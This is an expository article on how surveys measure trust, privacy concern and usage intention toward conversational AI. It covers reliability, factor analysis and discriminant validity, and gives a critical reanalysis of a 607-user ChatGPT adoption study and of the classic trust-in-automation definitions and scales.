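# Measuring Public Trust, Privacy Concern and Intention to Use Conversational AI

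## How a questionnaire turns an attitude into a score

Conversational AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that replies to people in ordinary language. Surveys of how the public regards it concentrate on trust, privacy concern and usage intention. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to a system, for example by relying on its output, because one expects it to perform well. Privacy concern is worry about how others collect, use, keep or share one's personal information. Usage intention is a person's stated plan to use a system in future, or stated likelihood of doing so, which is different from liking it or already using it. Researchers cannot observe any of these directly, so they ask people questions and infer the attitude from the answers. They call the inferred attribute a construct, or latent variable, and each question or statement an item.

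*What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* (2026) includes a typical item for trust, "I could depend on an AI chatbot for assistance while I am learning", and one for intention, "I would use an AI chatbot while I am learning". A typical item for privacy concern might be "I worry about what the company behind this chatbot does with my messages". Respondents usually mark their agreement on a five- or seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

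Small changes in wording can change which construct an item measures. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) includes the item "I trust the chatbot to handle sensitive information safely", which measures perceived privacy, the belief that one's information is safe with a particular system. Someone can believe this about one chatbot and still worry a great deal about personal data.

### One question or several

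Opinion polls often give each attitude a single question. *Generative AI in Saudi Arabia* (2026), a national survey, had 31 questions on six topics. It used one question to measure how far people rely on AI output, with answers that ranged from "full trust without review" to "no trust at all". A single question costs little to ask, and anyone can read the result, which is the percentage of people who chose each option.

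A single answer mixes the respondent's attitude with everything else that influenced the answer, and the researcher cannot separate them. Several answers make the separation possible, because the attitude is common to all of them and a momentary slip is not. *Scale validation in applied health research*, a tutorial on the method, gives the classical reasoning that if each measurement has its own random error, the errors increasingly cancel out as more measurements are taken. However, it adds that respondents cannot be returned to the state they were in before the previous question, so items are never pure repetitions of one another.

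People's answers depend partly on how the statements are worded. Larasati, De Liddo and Motta (2025), in *Human and AI Trust*, built a 16-item scale of laypeople's trust in medical AI and asked nine members of the public to think aloud about each statement. One statement described the system as using "appropriate methods", which some people took to mean ethical methods, others any methods that get the job done, and others the methods a human professional would use. The word "vendors" made one participant think of food. The researchers replaced "vendors" with "companies" but kept "appropriate" in the final version. If a survey had relied on that one statement, respondents would have been answering different questions without anyone noticing.

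A single question can still measure trust. Larasati and colleagues also asked 304 people for a plain rating of their trust, and it correlated with all eight parts of the long scale. The correlation was highest (.85) for "faith", meaning readiness to believe the system when unsure, and lowest (.58) for understanding how the system works. The plain rating therefore reflected faith more than the other parts, which a reader who saw only that rating could not have known. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) sensibly uses both a rating from 1 to 100 and longer scales, to see whether the overall judgement agrees with the specific ones. Many researchers use only the short form. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, reviewed 43 studies of whether people perceive algorithms as fair and found that 19 had measured fairness with one item.

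### The measurement model

Most scales rest on one equation, which applies to each item separately:

answer = intercept + loading × construct + error

Four of the trust statements in *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* can serve as a small scale. The table lists these statements with made-up numbers for answers from 1 to 5.

| Item | Intercept | Loading | Expected answer, construct at −1 | Expected answer, construct at +1 |
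|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall, I trust the chatbot" | 3.2 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| "I trust the information or support this chatbot provides" | 3.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| "The chatbot provides credible information" | 3.6 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| "I trust that this chatbot is honest and transparent" about its abilities and limits | 2.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

The construct has no natural unit, so researchers have to choose one. They commonly set the average respondent at zero and use one standard deviation as the unit. A person at +1 is then clearly more trusting than average.

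The intercept is the expected answer from a person whose level of the construct is zero. It differs between items because some statements are easier to agree with than others. At the same level of trust, people here agree more readily that a chatbot is credible (3.6) than that it is open about its limits (2.9). The loading is how many points the expected answer rises when the construct rises by one unit. An item with a loading near zero barely measures the construct, even if its wording seems relevant.

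Error is the difference between a person's answer and the answer the model predicts. Suppose a person at +1 answers 4, 5, 4 and 4, with errors of −0.1, +0.9, −0.3 and +0.5. The largest error is almost a full point, but the average answer, 4.25, is only a quarter of a point above the predicted average of 4.0. Part of the error is chance, such as a misreading or a passing mood. Another part comes from the item itself, such as the ethical reading of "appropriate", and would recur if the same person answered the item again.

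The equation treats answers as if they could take any value, although respondents can only tick whole numbers. Other models exist for ticked categories. The equation also can't establish that the construct is trust, because the researcher chooses that label after reading the items. For example, "The chatbot provides credible information" is strictly a statement of perceived trustworthiness, the belief that a system is able, safe and honest. A person can hold that belief without being willing to rely on the system.

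### Reliability, and what alpha leaves open

The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that is not random error. Researchers mostly estimate it with Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form, which applies when every item has first been put on the same footing with a standard deviation of one, alpha needs only the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

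For four items with an average correlation of .50, this is 2 divided by 2.5, or .80. The sum of four standardised items has a variance of 10, because each item contributes 1 and the twelve ordered pairs of items contribute an average of .50 each. If the shared part of each item's variance is also .50, the shared part of the total variance is 16 × .50 = 8, so eight tenths of the variance is common to the items and two tenths is error.

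Ten items with an average correlation of only .30 do just as well, because 3 divided by 3.7 is .81. The larger number of items makes up for their much weaker correlation. Cortina (1993), in *What Is Coefficient Alpha?*, complained that psychologists treated any value above .70 as adequate without considering the length of the scale. He also pointed out that adequacy depends on the use. The SAT, the American college admission test, is reliable enough to distinguish a score of 750 from one of 450, but not from one of 749.

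Random error hardly changes a national average, because it cancels out across a thousand respondents, but it does weaken correlations. If trust and intention truly correlate at .60 and each scale has a reliability of .80, the scores will correlate at about .48.

A high alpha does not show that a scale measures only one thing. Cortina constructed two sets of four items. In the first, every pair correlates at .30. In the second, items 1 and 2 correlate at .70, as do items 3 and 4, while all other pairs correlate at .10, so the set clearly measures two different things. Alpha is .63 for both sets because the average correlation is .30 in both. A longer scale can have a high alpha even when its items measure unrelated things. Eighteen items split evenly into two unrelated groups, with correlations of .50 within each group, still reach .85. Cortina also cites a 1977 simulation by Green, Lissitz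 and Mulaik in which ten items drew on five independent factors and alpha was .81.

A higher alpha is not always better, because very high values can come from near-duplicate items or narrow coverage of the construct (*Coefficient Alpha*). *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) used blocks of three trust items with alphas from .945 to .963, and analysed each item separately on the grounds that the items differ in concept. Under the alpha formula, these values imply an average correlation between items of about .85 to .90. The items may well differ in concept, but respondents hardly distinguished between them, and analysing the items separately cannot recover a distinction that is missing from the answers.

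Statisticians disagree about how useful alpha is. Sijtsma (2009), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness*, argued that it is unrelated to the internal structure of a test. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, defended it as a useful lower bound, meaning that true reliability is at least as high as alpha. These positions are compatible because alpha can be a cautious estimate of how much random error a score contains without showing what the score measures. The bound requires errors that are unrelated between items, and near-duplicate wording violates that requirement.

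Alpha also covers only one kind of error. Larasati and colleagues report an alpha of .948 for their full scale, but when people answered it twice within an hour, the agreement between the two occasions (an intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect) was .74.

### Factor analysis and fit

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many things a set of items measures. It examines the pattern of correlations among the items, not just the average correlation. A factor represents a construct statistically, as a single unobserved variable that would account for the correlations among a group of items.

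In exploratory factor analysis, researchers do not specify in advance which items belong together. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) began with this method. Its 14 candidate items came from five areas, including competence, integrity and social-emotional responsiveness. These areas served only to ensure breadth and did not determine the number of factors. Researchers often choose that number using parallel analysis, which keeps only factors that explain more variation than factors extracted from random data.

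Questionnaire items may not group as the theory predicts. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), an experiment on whether an AI's apparent national origin affects its influence, used an eleven-item trust scale by Choung and colleagues. They had written items for benevolence, integrity and competence, but an exploratory analysis combined the benevolence and integrity items into one factor, "human-like trust".

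In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first specifies the factors and their items, and the computer then checks how closely this model can reproduce the observed correlations. A one-factor model fails on Cortina's paired set. If one factor lay behind all four items, the correlation between any two would equal the product of their standardised loadings. Multiplying the correlation of items 1 and 2 by that of items 3 and 4 would then give the product of all four loadings, and so would multiplying the correlation of items 1 and 3 by that of items 2 and 4. But the first calculation gives .49 and the second gives .01, so no set of loadings can reproduce the correlations. A two-factor model can, with loadings of about .84 and a correlation between the factors of about .14.

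No model fits real data exactly, so researchers report indices of how closely a model fits. The two most common indices compare chi-square, a measure of total misfit, with the model's degrees of freedom, which is roughly the misfit expected from chance alone.

RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) measures a model's excess misfit per degree of freedom, adjusted for sample size, and zero is the best value. Larasati and colleagues tested a model with eight factors and two items per factor on 300 respondents. The 16 items have 136 variances and covariances for the model to reproduce, and the model estimates 60 quantities, which leaves 76 degrees of freedom. Chi-square was 124.2, which exceeds the degrees of freedom by 48.2. Dividing this excess by 76 and then by 299 (the sample size minus one), and taking the square root, gives an RMSEA of .046.

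The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the same excess misfit with that of a baseline model in which no items correlate with each other. The best possible value is 1. The eight-factor model had a CFI of .987, so it had 98.7 per cent less excess misfit than the baseline.

When the same researchers fitted a single factor to the same answers, CFI fell to .836 and RMSEA rose to .138. Yet the scale's overall alpha is .948, so Cortina's warning applies to real data on trust in AI as well as to constructed examples.

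The cutoffs for acceptable fit are conventions. Larasati and colleagues wanted a CFI above .95 and an RMSEA below .06, while Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, accepted .90 and .07. The single-factor model fails by either standard, but many models meet only the looser one. Sun and colleagues also explored the structure in one sample and confirmed it in a fresh one, which is a stricter test than Larasati and colleagues used. This probably matters more than the choice of cutoff, because a structure always looks good in the data that suggested it.

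A scale's factor structure may not hold in a new sample. When Tolsdorf and colleagues gave a published twelve-item trust scale to 122 Americans, they found support for three factors instead of the original four. They also discarded a published AI literacy scale altogether.

Poor fit can also point to a particular flaw. *The persuasive power of large language models* rejected the three-factor version of the trust scale and reported that the errors of two benevolence items were strongly related. Allowing for that relation would have reduced chi-square by about 95, when a reduction of about 4 is statistically significant. One item described an AI that "likely cares about our well-being", the other an AI "likely sincerely concerned" about its users' problems. The items were so similar that answering one more or less answered the other. The alphas of the two subscales, .94 and .95, did not reveal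 this overlap.

### Telling two constructs apart

Estimating the effect of trust on intention in a survey requires trust items and intention items that measure different things. Evidence that they do is called discriminant validity, and there are two common checks for it.

One test of whether two constructs are distinct uses the average variance extracted (AVE), which is the mean of the squared standardised loadings of a construct's items. If four trust items each have a standardised loading of .71, the AVE is .50, so trust accounts for half of the variation in its items. The test requires a construct to share more variance with its own items than with any other construct. In this example, the squared correlation between trust and perceived privacy would have to be below .50, which means a correlation below .71. The squared correlation would also have to be below the AVE for perceived privacy.

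The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) uses only the correlations between items. It divides the average correlation between items from different scales by the geometric mean of the average correlations within each scale. Suppose the average correlation is .50 among trust items, .72 among perceived-privacy items, and .30 between trust and privacy items. The geometric mean of .50 and .72 is .60, so HTMT is .30/.60, or .50. If the average correlation between trust and privacy items were .54, HTMT would be .90, and the two scales would be nearly interchangeable.

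The division is needed because noisy items correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, prove that HTMT is algebraically the same as the correlation between two scale scores, corrected for unreliability with standardised alpha. HTMT therefore estimates the correlation between the constructs. Like alpha, it assumes that all items of a scale load equally. *HTMT2* relaxes this assumption with a revised formula.

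When Larasati and colleagues applied both checks to their eight factors, HTMT between perceived reliability and perceived helpfulness was .945, and five of the 28 pairs exceeded .85. Reliability shared more variance with helpfulness (.854) than with its own two items (.585). So one factor is too few for this scale, and eight are probably too many. The eight-factor model's excellent fit did not reveal this overlap, because such a model allows two factors to correlate almost perfectly. The scale separated well from general propensity to trust, with no HTMT ratio above .66.

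Rönkkö and Cho treat discriminant validity as a matter of degree. They estimate the correlation between two factors and look at the upper limit of its 95 per cent confidence interval. They see no evidence of a problem if that limit is below .8, a marginal problem if it is from .8 to .9, a moderate one if it is from .9 to 1, and a severe one if the interval includes 1. They add that no cutoff can replace thought. For example, two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below, both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at about .45. Similarly, a modest correlation between a trust scale and a distrust scale does not prove that distrust is a separate attitude.

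### Reflective scales and composites

Everything so far assumes that the construct causes the answers. For example, a person agrees that they trust the chatbot's information because they trust the chatbot. Scales based on this assumption are called reflective. Their items should correlate, and dropping one makes the measurement less precise without changing what is being measured.

A composite is a weighted sum that the researcher defines. The Saudi survey asked people to tick their areas of concern, including data privacy, intellectual property and job displacement. A count of the ticks would be a good index of how many worries a person has, but those worries need not reflect a single attitude. Someone afraid of losing a job may not care about intellectual property. Alpha is therefore irrelevant to such an index, and dropping an item changes what the index measures.

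In practice, the distinction between factors and composites is not always clear. A simple average of four trust items is a composite that includes measurement error, even when the researcher treats the items as reflecting trust. Structural equation modelling estimates constructs and the relations between them together, but some forms of it use weighted sums instead of factors. Partial least squares is the best known of these. Larasati and colleagues describe their eight domains as influences on trust. Each pair of items may reflect its own domain, but a total over all eight is then closer to a composite, so its alpha of .948 matters less than it seems to.

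A composite score can also combine constructs that a reader would want to keep separate. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) merged its trust and privacy subscales into one score of overall confidence. If two groups differ on that score, they may differ in trust, perceived privacy or both.

Even a well-built reflective scale can show a difference in trust between groups that are equally trusting. Suppose researchers give the four trust items from the table to people in two countries, and one translation uses a slightly milder word for "trust", which appears in three of the items. If the intercepts of those three items each rise by 0.4 points, the average score in that country rises by 0.3 points, although its people are no more trusting. One standard deviation of trust is 0.75 points on this scale, so the translation alone produces a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, which is large enough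 to be reported as news.

The checks above would not catch this if the researchers ran them separately in each country. Adding a constant to everyone's answers to an item leaves every correlation unchanged, so alpha, AVE, HTMT and the fit of the factor model would stay the same. Measurement invariance means that the items relate to the construct in the same way in every group, and researchers need a separate test on both groups together to check for it. Until they run that test, averages of 3.6 in one country and 3.3 in the other could reflect a difference in trust or only a difference in what the same score means.

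## Intention to use: a survey of 607 ChatGPT users

Researchers often measure trust in chatbots because they expect trust to explain who will use them. Most ask people whether they intend to use a chatbot, rather than observing their use, and then estimate a path from trust to intention. The path is the number of standard deviations by which intention rises when trust rises by one standard deviation and the model's other predictors stay the same. This practice comes from social psychology and is much older than chatbots.

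### From beliefs to intention

Under the theory of reasoned action, which Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen set out in 1975, people generally do what they intend to do. Their intention depends on their attitude (whether they think the act would be good or bad) and on the subjective norm (whether they believe people who matter to them want them to do it). Ajzen later extended this into the theory of planned behaviour by adding perceived behavioural control, the belief that one is able to do it. A student may think well of ChatGPT and have friends who recommend it, yet not intend to use it because the university blocks it.

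Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI Literacy with the TPB-TAM Framework*, applied this theory to 1,006 Chinese university students and generative AI. The paths to intention were .327 from attitude, .263 from perceived control and .162 from the subjective norm. (One passage of the article assigns the .327 to trust, but none of its hypotheses links trust directly to intention.)

Fred Davis developed the Technology Acceptance Model (1989) to predict whether office workers would take up new software. It starts from two beliefs, perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use. Davis measured usefulness with items such as "Using CHART-MASTER in my job would enable me to accomplish tasks more quickly" (CHART-MASTER was a graphics program), and ease of use with items such as "Learning to operate CHART-MASTER would be easy for me". In the model, perceived ease of use increases perceived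 usefulness, which raises intention both directly and through attitude. Intention then leads to use.

In 2003 Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues merged eight such models into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT).

| Construct | Typical item | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | "I would find the system useful in my job" | Intention |
| Effort expectancy | "I would find the system easy to use" | Intention |
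| Social influence | "People who are important to me think that I should use the system" | Intention |
| Facilitating conditions | "I have the resources necessary to use the system" | Use |
| Behavioural intention | "I intend to use the system in the next n months" | Use |

A 2012 version for consumers, UTAUT2, added enjoyment, price and habit. Trust appears in none of these models. Researchers added it later for technologies such as online shops, where users risk a loss.

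### The survey and its arithmetic

In *Investigating the Impact of User Trust on the Adoption and Use*, Choudhury and Shamszare (2023) treat trust as the first factor in the sequence leading to use. In February and March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, they surveyed 607 American adults who used it at least once a month, through a survey panel company.

Respondents rated seven trust items on a four-point scale. These included "ChatGPT is competent in providing the information and guidance I need" and statements about its honesty, harmlessness and protection of privacy. Three further items measured intention:

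- "I am willing to use ChatGPT for healthcare related queries"
- "I am willing to take decisions based on the recommendations provided by ChatGPT"
- "I am willing to use ChatGPT in future"

A single question covered use, with answers from "once a month" (182 people) to "almost every day" (118).

The standardised path from trust to intention was .711, and the model explained 50.5 per cent of the variance in intention. These figures are the same finding, because trust is the only predictor of intention in the model. The path therefore equals the correlation between trust and intention, and the share of variance explained is its square. Squaring .711 gives .5055, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

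The model explained only 9.8 per cent of the variance in use. Use has two overlapping predictors, with paths of .221 from trust and .114 from intention. Trust is related to use both directly and through intention (.711 × .114 = .081), so its correlation with use is .221 + .081 = .302. The same reasoning gives a correlation of .271 between intention and use. Multiplying each path by its correlation and adding the products (.221 × .302 + .114 × .271) gives .098. Trust alone would have explained 9.1 per cent (.302 squared), so intention, which all these theories place immediately before behaviour, added less than one percentage point.

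The article misreports three figures. It gives .302 as the direct effect of trust on use, but this is the total effect. It gives the indirect effect as .113, but the product of the two paths is .081. It reports a mean of 3.33 for the frequency question, but the counts of answers yield 2.33, probably because the software stored the answers as 2 to 5. This last error does not affect the correlations.

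### Why use was harder to explain

Some of the drop from 50.5 to 9.8 per cent comes from measuring use with a single, error-prone question. Respondents also reported use by choosing a frequency, whereas they expressed trust and intention by agreeing with favourable statements about ChatGPT. A habit of agreeing could therefore strengthen the link between trust and intention, but not the link between either of them and use.

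The sample excludes people who used ChatGPT less than monthly, which narrows the range of use. If trust and use correlated at .50 among adults in general, and the standard deviation of use were half as large among monthly users, the correlation among those users would be about .28 by the standard formula for range restriction.

The intention items were also a poor match for the outcome. Ajzen and Fishbein held that intention predicts behaviour well only when the questions about each concern the same act, context and period. None of the three items mentions how often a person means to use ChatGPT. Average agreement with the healthcare item was 3.10 out of 4, yet only 44 of the 607 people gave health queries as their main use. Someone who would ask ChatGPT about a rash once a year could agree with that item. People who write a lot for work may also use a chatbot daily without trusting it much.

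### What a strong path proves

People who rated ChatGPT as trustworthy also tended to say they were willing to use it (path coefficient .711), but this does not show which came first. If Choudhury and Shamszare had modelled intention as the predictor of trust, the coefficient would still have been .711 and the variance explained 50.5 per cent. People who already rely on a chatbot may well come to regard it as trustworthy.

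The same difficulty appears in a second article about the same 607 people. In *The Impact of Performance Expectancy, Workload, Risk, and Satisfaction on Trust*, Choudhury and Shamszare (2024) describe their hypothesis as performance expectancy increasing with trust. Their model instead estimates the effect of performance expectancy on trust, with a path coefficient of .598. They count this result as support for the hypothesis, but they could not have determined the direction of the effect from answers collected on a single occasion.

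It is also doubtful that the trust and intention items measure two different things. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio between the two scales was .896, with a confidence interval from .827 to .962. The ratio is just below the study's cutoff of .90, but by Rönkkö and Cho's guideline, an upper limit above .9 indicates a moderate problem. The wording of the survey explains much of the overlap. Choudhury and Shamszare define trust as willingness to take chances on ChatGPT's recommendations, and one of their intention items is about willingness to make decisions based on those recommendations. The trust items mostly measure perceived trustworthiness instead.

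A smaller path coefficient in another study does not necessarily mean a much weaker relation between trust and intention. Zhu (2026), in *Supporting creative agency*, surveyed 450 art students in Zhejiang, China, and found a path of .425 from trust to intention, while the correlation between the two was .699. The path is lower than the correlation because the model also includes five other predictors of intention, among them performance expectancy and social influence.

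### Same person, same day, same words

Common method variance is variation that two scores share only because researchers collected both in the same way. A good mood, a wish to seem consistent or a habit of agreeing can raise a person's answers about both trust and intention. If such influences account for a fifth of the variance in each score, and the attitudes behind the other four fifths correlate at .40, the scores will correlate at .8 × .40 + .2, or .52.

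Some of the 607 users may have been agreeing with statements without much thought. In their second article, Choudhury and Shamszare report that people agreed about as strongly that using ChatGPT was "mentally demanding" (3.21 out of 4) as that it was competent (3.20). Yet they leaned towards disagreeing that they had to work hard to use it (2.20).

Researchers usually respond with a statistical check, but the most popular one, Harman's test, is weak. They extract a single factor from all the items and see no serious problem if it accounts for less than half of the variance. The influence in the example above would pass easily, although it raises the correlation by .12. *Understanding ChatGPT adoption among medical students* (Lone, Alshebami and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 41 per cent of the variance among 243 students at a Saudi university, and rightly adds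 that the test cannot rule out shared method variance.

Zhu also used a better check, which lets every item load on an additional common factor. The comparative fit index rose only from .982 to .985. Chi-square fell by 50.6 for 26 extra loadings. A fall of about 39 would be statistically significant, so there is probably some shared variance, though not much. Comparing the trust path with and without the common factor would have been more informative than the change in fit.

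A more direct remedy is to measure intention and use at different times. Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw did this in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989) with 107 business students and a word processor. Intention after a one-hour introduction correlated at .35 with use 14 weeks later. When they measured both at the end of the 14 weeks, the correlation was .63. Answering both sets of questions on the same day may have inflated the second figure, but by then the students also knew the program and could judge their own plans better.

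Wording can create correlations too. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, in *Predicting Survey Responses* (2014), used language-processing algorithms to estimate the similarity in meaning between items in several workplace questionnaires. Semantic similarity alone explained 60 to 86 per cent of the variance in the response patterns, except in a personality test. Gefen and Larsen, in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research* (2017), reconstructed much of the Technology Acceptance Model from how words occur together in unrelated newspaper articles. If an algorithm can predict a path without any responses, the path may mostly show that respondents understood the questions.

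### The case for the models

Spector, in *Method Variance in Organizational Research* (2006), answered part of this criticism well by arguing that if a shared method inflated all correlations, every measure in a questionnaire would correlate with every other, which does not happen. Among the students surveyed by Lone and colleagues, guilt about using ChatGPT correlated at −.08 with intention and .01 with reported use, although all the answers came from one questionnaire. This argument only counts against a uniform influence. A general liking for ChatGPT could still raise both trust and intention without affecting guilt.

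Gefen and Larsen did not mean their result about wording as an attack. Respondents' answers fitted the model significantly better than the newspaper text did, so the answers reflected more than the language alone. Related beliefs also call for related words, and a questionnaire that avoided all overlap in wording would probably measure those beliefs badly.

Experiments provide the best evidence that intention affects behaviour. Webb and Sheeran's *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that succeeded in changing people's intentions. An average change of .66 standard deviations in intention led to a change of .36 standard deviations in behaviour. None of the experiments involved chatbots, but their results make it hard to dismiss intention as only a reflection of people's other survey answers.

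The theory of planned behaviour also allows for a weak link between intention and use, since people cannot always do what they intend. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations and found obstacles of this kind. Of the workers who believed ChatGPT could halve the time a task took them, only about 23 per cent planned to use it within two weeks. Those without such plans gave reasons that included a need for training (42 per cent) and restrictions by their employer (36 per cent).

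They also ran an experiment on the first step of Davis's chain, described in an earlier version of the study, *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (2024). A random group of workers saw expert assessments of how much time ChatGPT could save in their own tasks. The gap between the workers' beliefs and the experts' shrank by about 15 per cent, but intention barely moved, and two weeks later the informed workers had used ChatGPT no more than the others. The Technology Acceptance Model's path from usefulness to intention could still be real, but only if it is weak. Beliefs had changed only a little, and the tiny effect on intention was within the range that the ordinary correlation between belief and intention would predict.

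### Intention, continuation, attitude and past use

Chatbot studies differ widely on how closely intention is related to use, largely because researchers use the same names for different things. The intention item in *What Drives Students' Use of AI Chatbots?* is "I would use an AI chatbot while I am learning". It gives no period, so a student can agree without having any plan. The Danish question is much stricter because it is limited to named tasks and the next two weeks.

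People who already use a chatbot can only intend to continue using it. Lone and colleagues adapted their 2026 intention items from the UTAUT2 questionnaire, whose items refer explicitly to continued use, as in "I intend to continue using mobile Internet in the future". *Understanding the usefulness–risk paradox in AI writing tool adoption* (2026) describes a sample made up entirely of users and combines intention with reported use in a single construct, "behavioral engagement". Its rationale is that such students move back and forth between planning to use a tool and using it. That describes habitual users fairly well, but a combined score cannot show whether intention leads to use. Other researchers merge attitude with use, as in a seven-country survey of emotional support from chatbots.

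Attitude also differs from intention, since a student who agrees that "using ChatGPT for coursework is a good idea" may have no plans to do it. Past use is a matter of fact, and the clearest questions about it ask for a count. *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention* (2026), a survey of 504 first-year students, covered both how many days they used generative AI and how long they used it each day.

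The table shows how much the measure of use matters.

| Study | Measure of reported use | Correlation with intention |
|---|---|---|
| Lone and colleagues | Two statements rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | .777 |
| Choudhury and Shamszare | One question on frequency | .271 (calculated from the paths) |
| Zhang and colleagues | One question on frequency | .181 |
| *Utility judgments, risk concerns, and generative AI use intention* | Number of days used | .242 |
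| The same survey | Daily time | −.006 |

Intention explains 60 per cent of the variance in use when students report use by agreeing with statements, but 3 to 7 per cent when people report how often they use the tool. The samples differ in other ways, so the form of the question may not account for the whole difference. But in Lone and colleagues' data, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio between intention and use was .912, above their cutoff of .90, which suggests that their students answered both sets of statements in much the same way.

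### Stated plans and recorded use

Self-reports of frequency also contain errors. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites research in which Facebook users overestimated their time on the site and underestimated their number of visits. For chatbots, self-reports seem adequate for the simpler question of whether someone used one at all. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), researchers allowed a random subset of students to use AI for a learning task. Permission raised use by 65.9 percentage points according to records from ChatGPT accounts the researchers provided, and by 60.9 points according to the students' own reports. These are group averages, so they do not show that each student reported correctly.

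People's reports of what they use chatbots for also look plausible. Students at an American liberal arts college most often reported using generative AI to explain concepts, and *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) notes that logs of ChatGPT and Claude conversations show a broadly similar pattern. However, the logs came from other people, and students may still under-report uses they consider improper.

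Recorded use is very uneven, which a four-point frequency scale does not show. *Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany* drew on web-tracking data for 1,367 people from December 2022 to October 2023. About 12 per cent visited ChatGPT. Half of them did so four times or fewer, while the most active made 400 visits.

None of this chatbot research compares a person's stated intention with a later record of that person's use. *Real-World Meditation App Engagement* (2026) does so for a meditation app. At download, people planned a median of 300 minutes over the first 30 days, but the app recorded a median of 16. Planned and actual minutes correlated at .09. The gap may well be smaller for chatbots, because asking a chatbot a question takes far less discipline than meditating.

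### Intention after mass adoption

Davis developed his model for people deciding whether to take up an unfamiliar program. More than a billion people now use AI, and most of them have already made that decision. Even in early 2023, the 607 users agreed more strongly with "I am willing to use ChatGPT in future" than with any other trust or intention item (3.38 out of 4). When nearly everyone in a sample agrees with an item, researchers can learn little from it about how those people differ. Similarly, Zhu left use out of the model because every student in the sample already used generative AI. Some people may also use AI without intending to, since Zhang and colleagues observe that students use it inside everyday tools without noticing.

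The original question still makes sense for people who have never used a chatbot. The Danish workers who had never used ChatGPT intended to start using it in only 3.3 per cent of the tasks where they believed it could halve their working time, compared with 36.3 per cent among workers who had used it before and held the same belief.

For existing users, an intention item is more informative when it names a task with something at stake, such as acting on a chatbot's advice about health or money. But many researchers use "trust" to mean willingness to act on advice that could be wrong. If they also count that willingness as intention, they are almost certain to find a strong path from trust to intention.

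## A trust questionnaire for machines, tested on a chatbot and a self-driving car

Researchers often define trust in AI as a willingness to take a risk but measure it by asking people whether the system is competent and honest, as Choudhury and Shamszare did. This mismatch goes back to older research on trust in people and machines. Most questionnaire items in use today are based on three definitions from that research.

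### Managers, autopilots and spreadsheets

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust between people at work as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Three beliefs support this willingness: that the other party has ability, benevolence (wishes one well) and integrity (keeps to acceptable principles). These are beliefs about trustworthiness, and Mayer and Davis measured them separately from trust in a 1999 questionnaire about senior managers. To measure trust, they asked employees questions such as whether they would let top management control their future in the company.

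Lee and See (2004) adapted the idea to automation. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. On this view, trust is an expectation, and relying on the machine is a separate behaviour that may not follow. The expectation rests on the system's performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, describe Lee and See's definition as the most common in research on trust in AI. Under it, agreeing with the questionnaire item "The system is reliable" comes close to trust itself, whereas for Mayer and colleagues it is only a reason to trust.

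McKnight and colleagues (2011) wrote about ordinary software, which has no motives. They replaced ability with functionality, integrity with reliability and benevolence with helpfulness. As Larasati and colleagues explain, McKnight's team also separates trust in a specific technology from a person's general propensity to trust and from institution-based trust, or trust in the surrounding conditions and safeguards.

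| Belief about | Managers | Automation | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Ability: "Top management is very capable of performing its job" | Performance: "The system is reliable" | Functionality: "Excel has the functionality I need" |
| Principles | Integrity: "Top management has a strong sense of justice" | Process: a statement that one understands how the system behaves | Reliability: "Excel is a very reliable piece of software" |
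| Goodwill | Benevolence: "Top management is very concerned about my welfare" | Purpose: "I am suspicious of the system's intent, action, or output" (reversed) | Helpfulness: "Excel supplies my need for help through a help function" |

The same word can therefore stand for different beliefs. "Reliable" describes how well an autopilot performs, but for Excel it replaces integrity. Excel's counterpart to benevolence is a help menu, which was reasonable for a spreadsheet. A chatbot converses with people and can seem kind, so some newer scales measure benevolence again.

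### Twelve statements about a machine

Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000) built the trust questionnaire that AI researchers use most from words that people associate with trust, not from any of these definitions. They grouped the words by similarity and wrote 12 statements from the groups. Seven express trust and five express distrust, and respondents rate each from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Some researchers call the questionnaire the Trust between People and Automation scale and others call it the Trust in Automation Scale. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues list the two names as separate instruments in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*.

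Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one dimension, because participants' ratings of the two correlated at −.95 to −.96. But the participants were rating words, and a word such as "honesty" is close to trust and far from distrust in meaning, regardless of how anyone feels about a particular machine. The correlation therefore could not show that people's answers about one machine would follow the same pattern.

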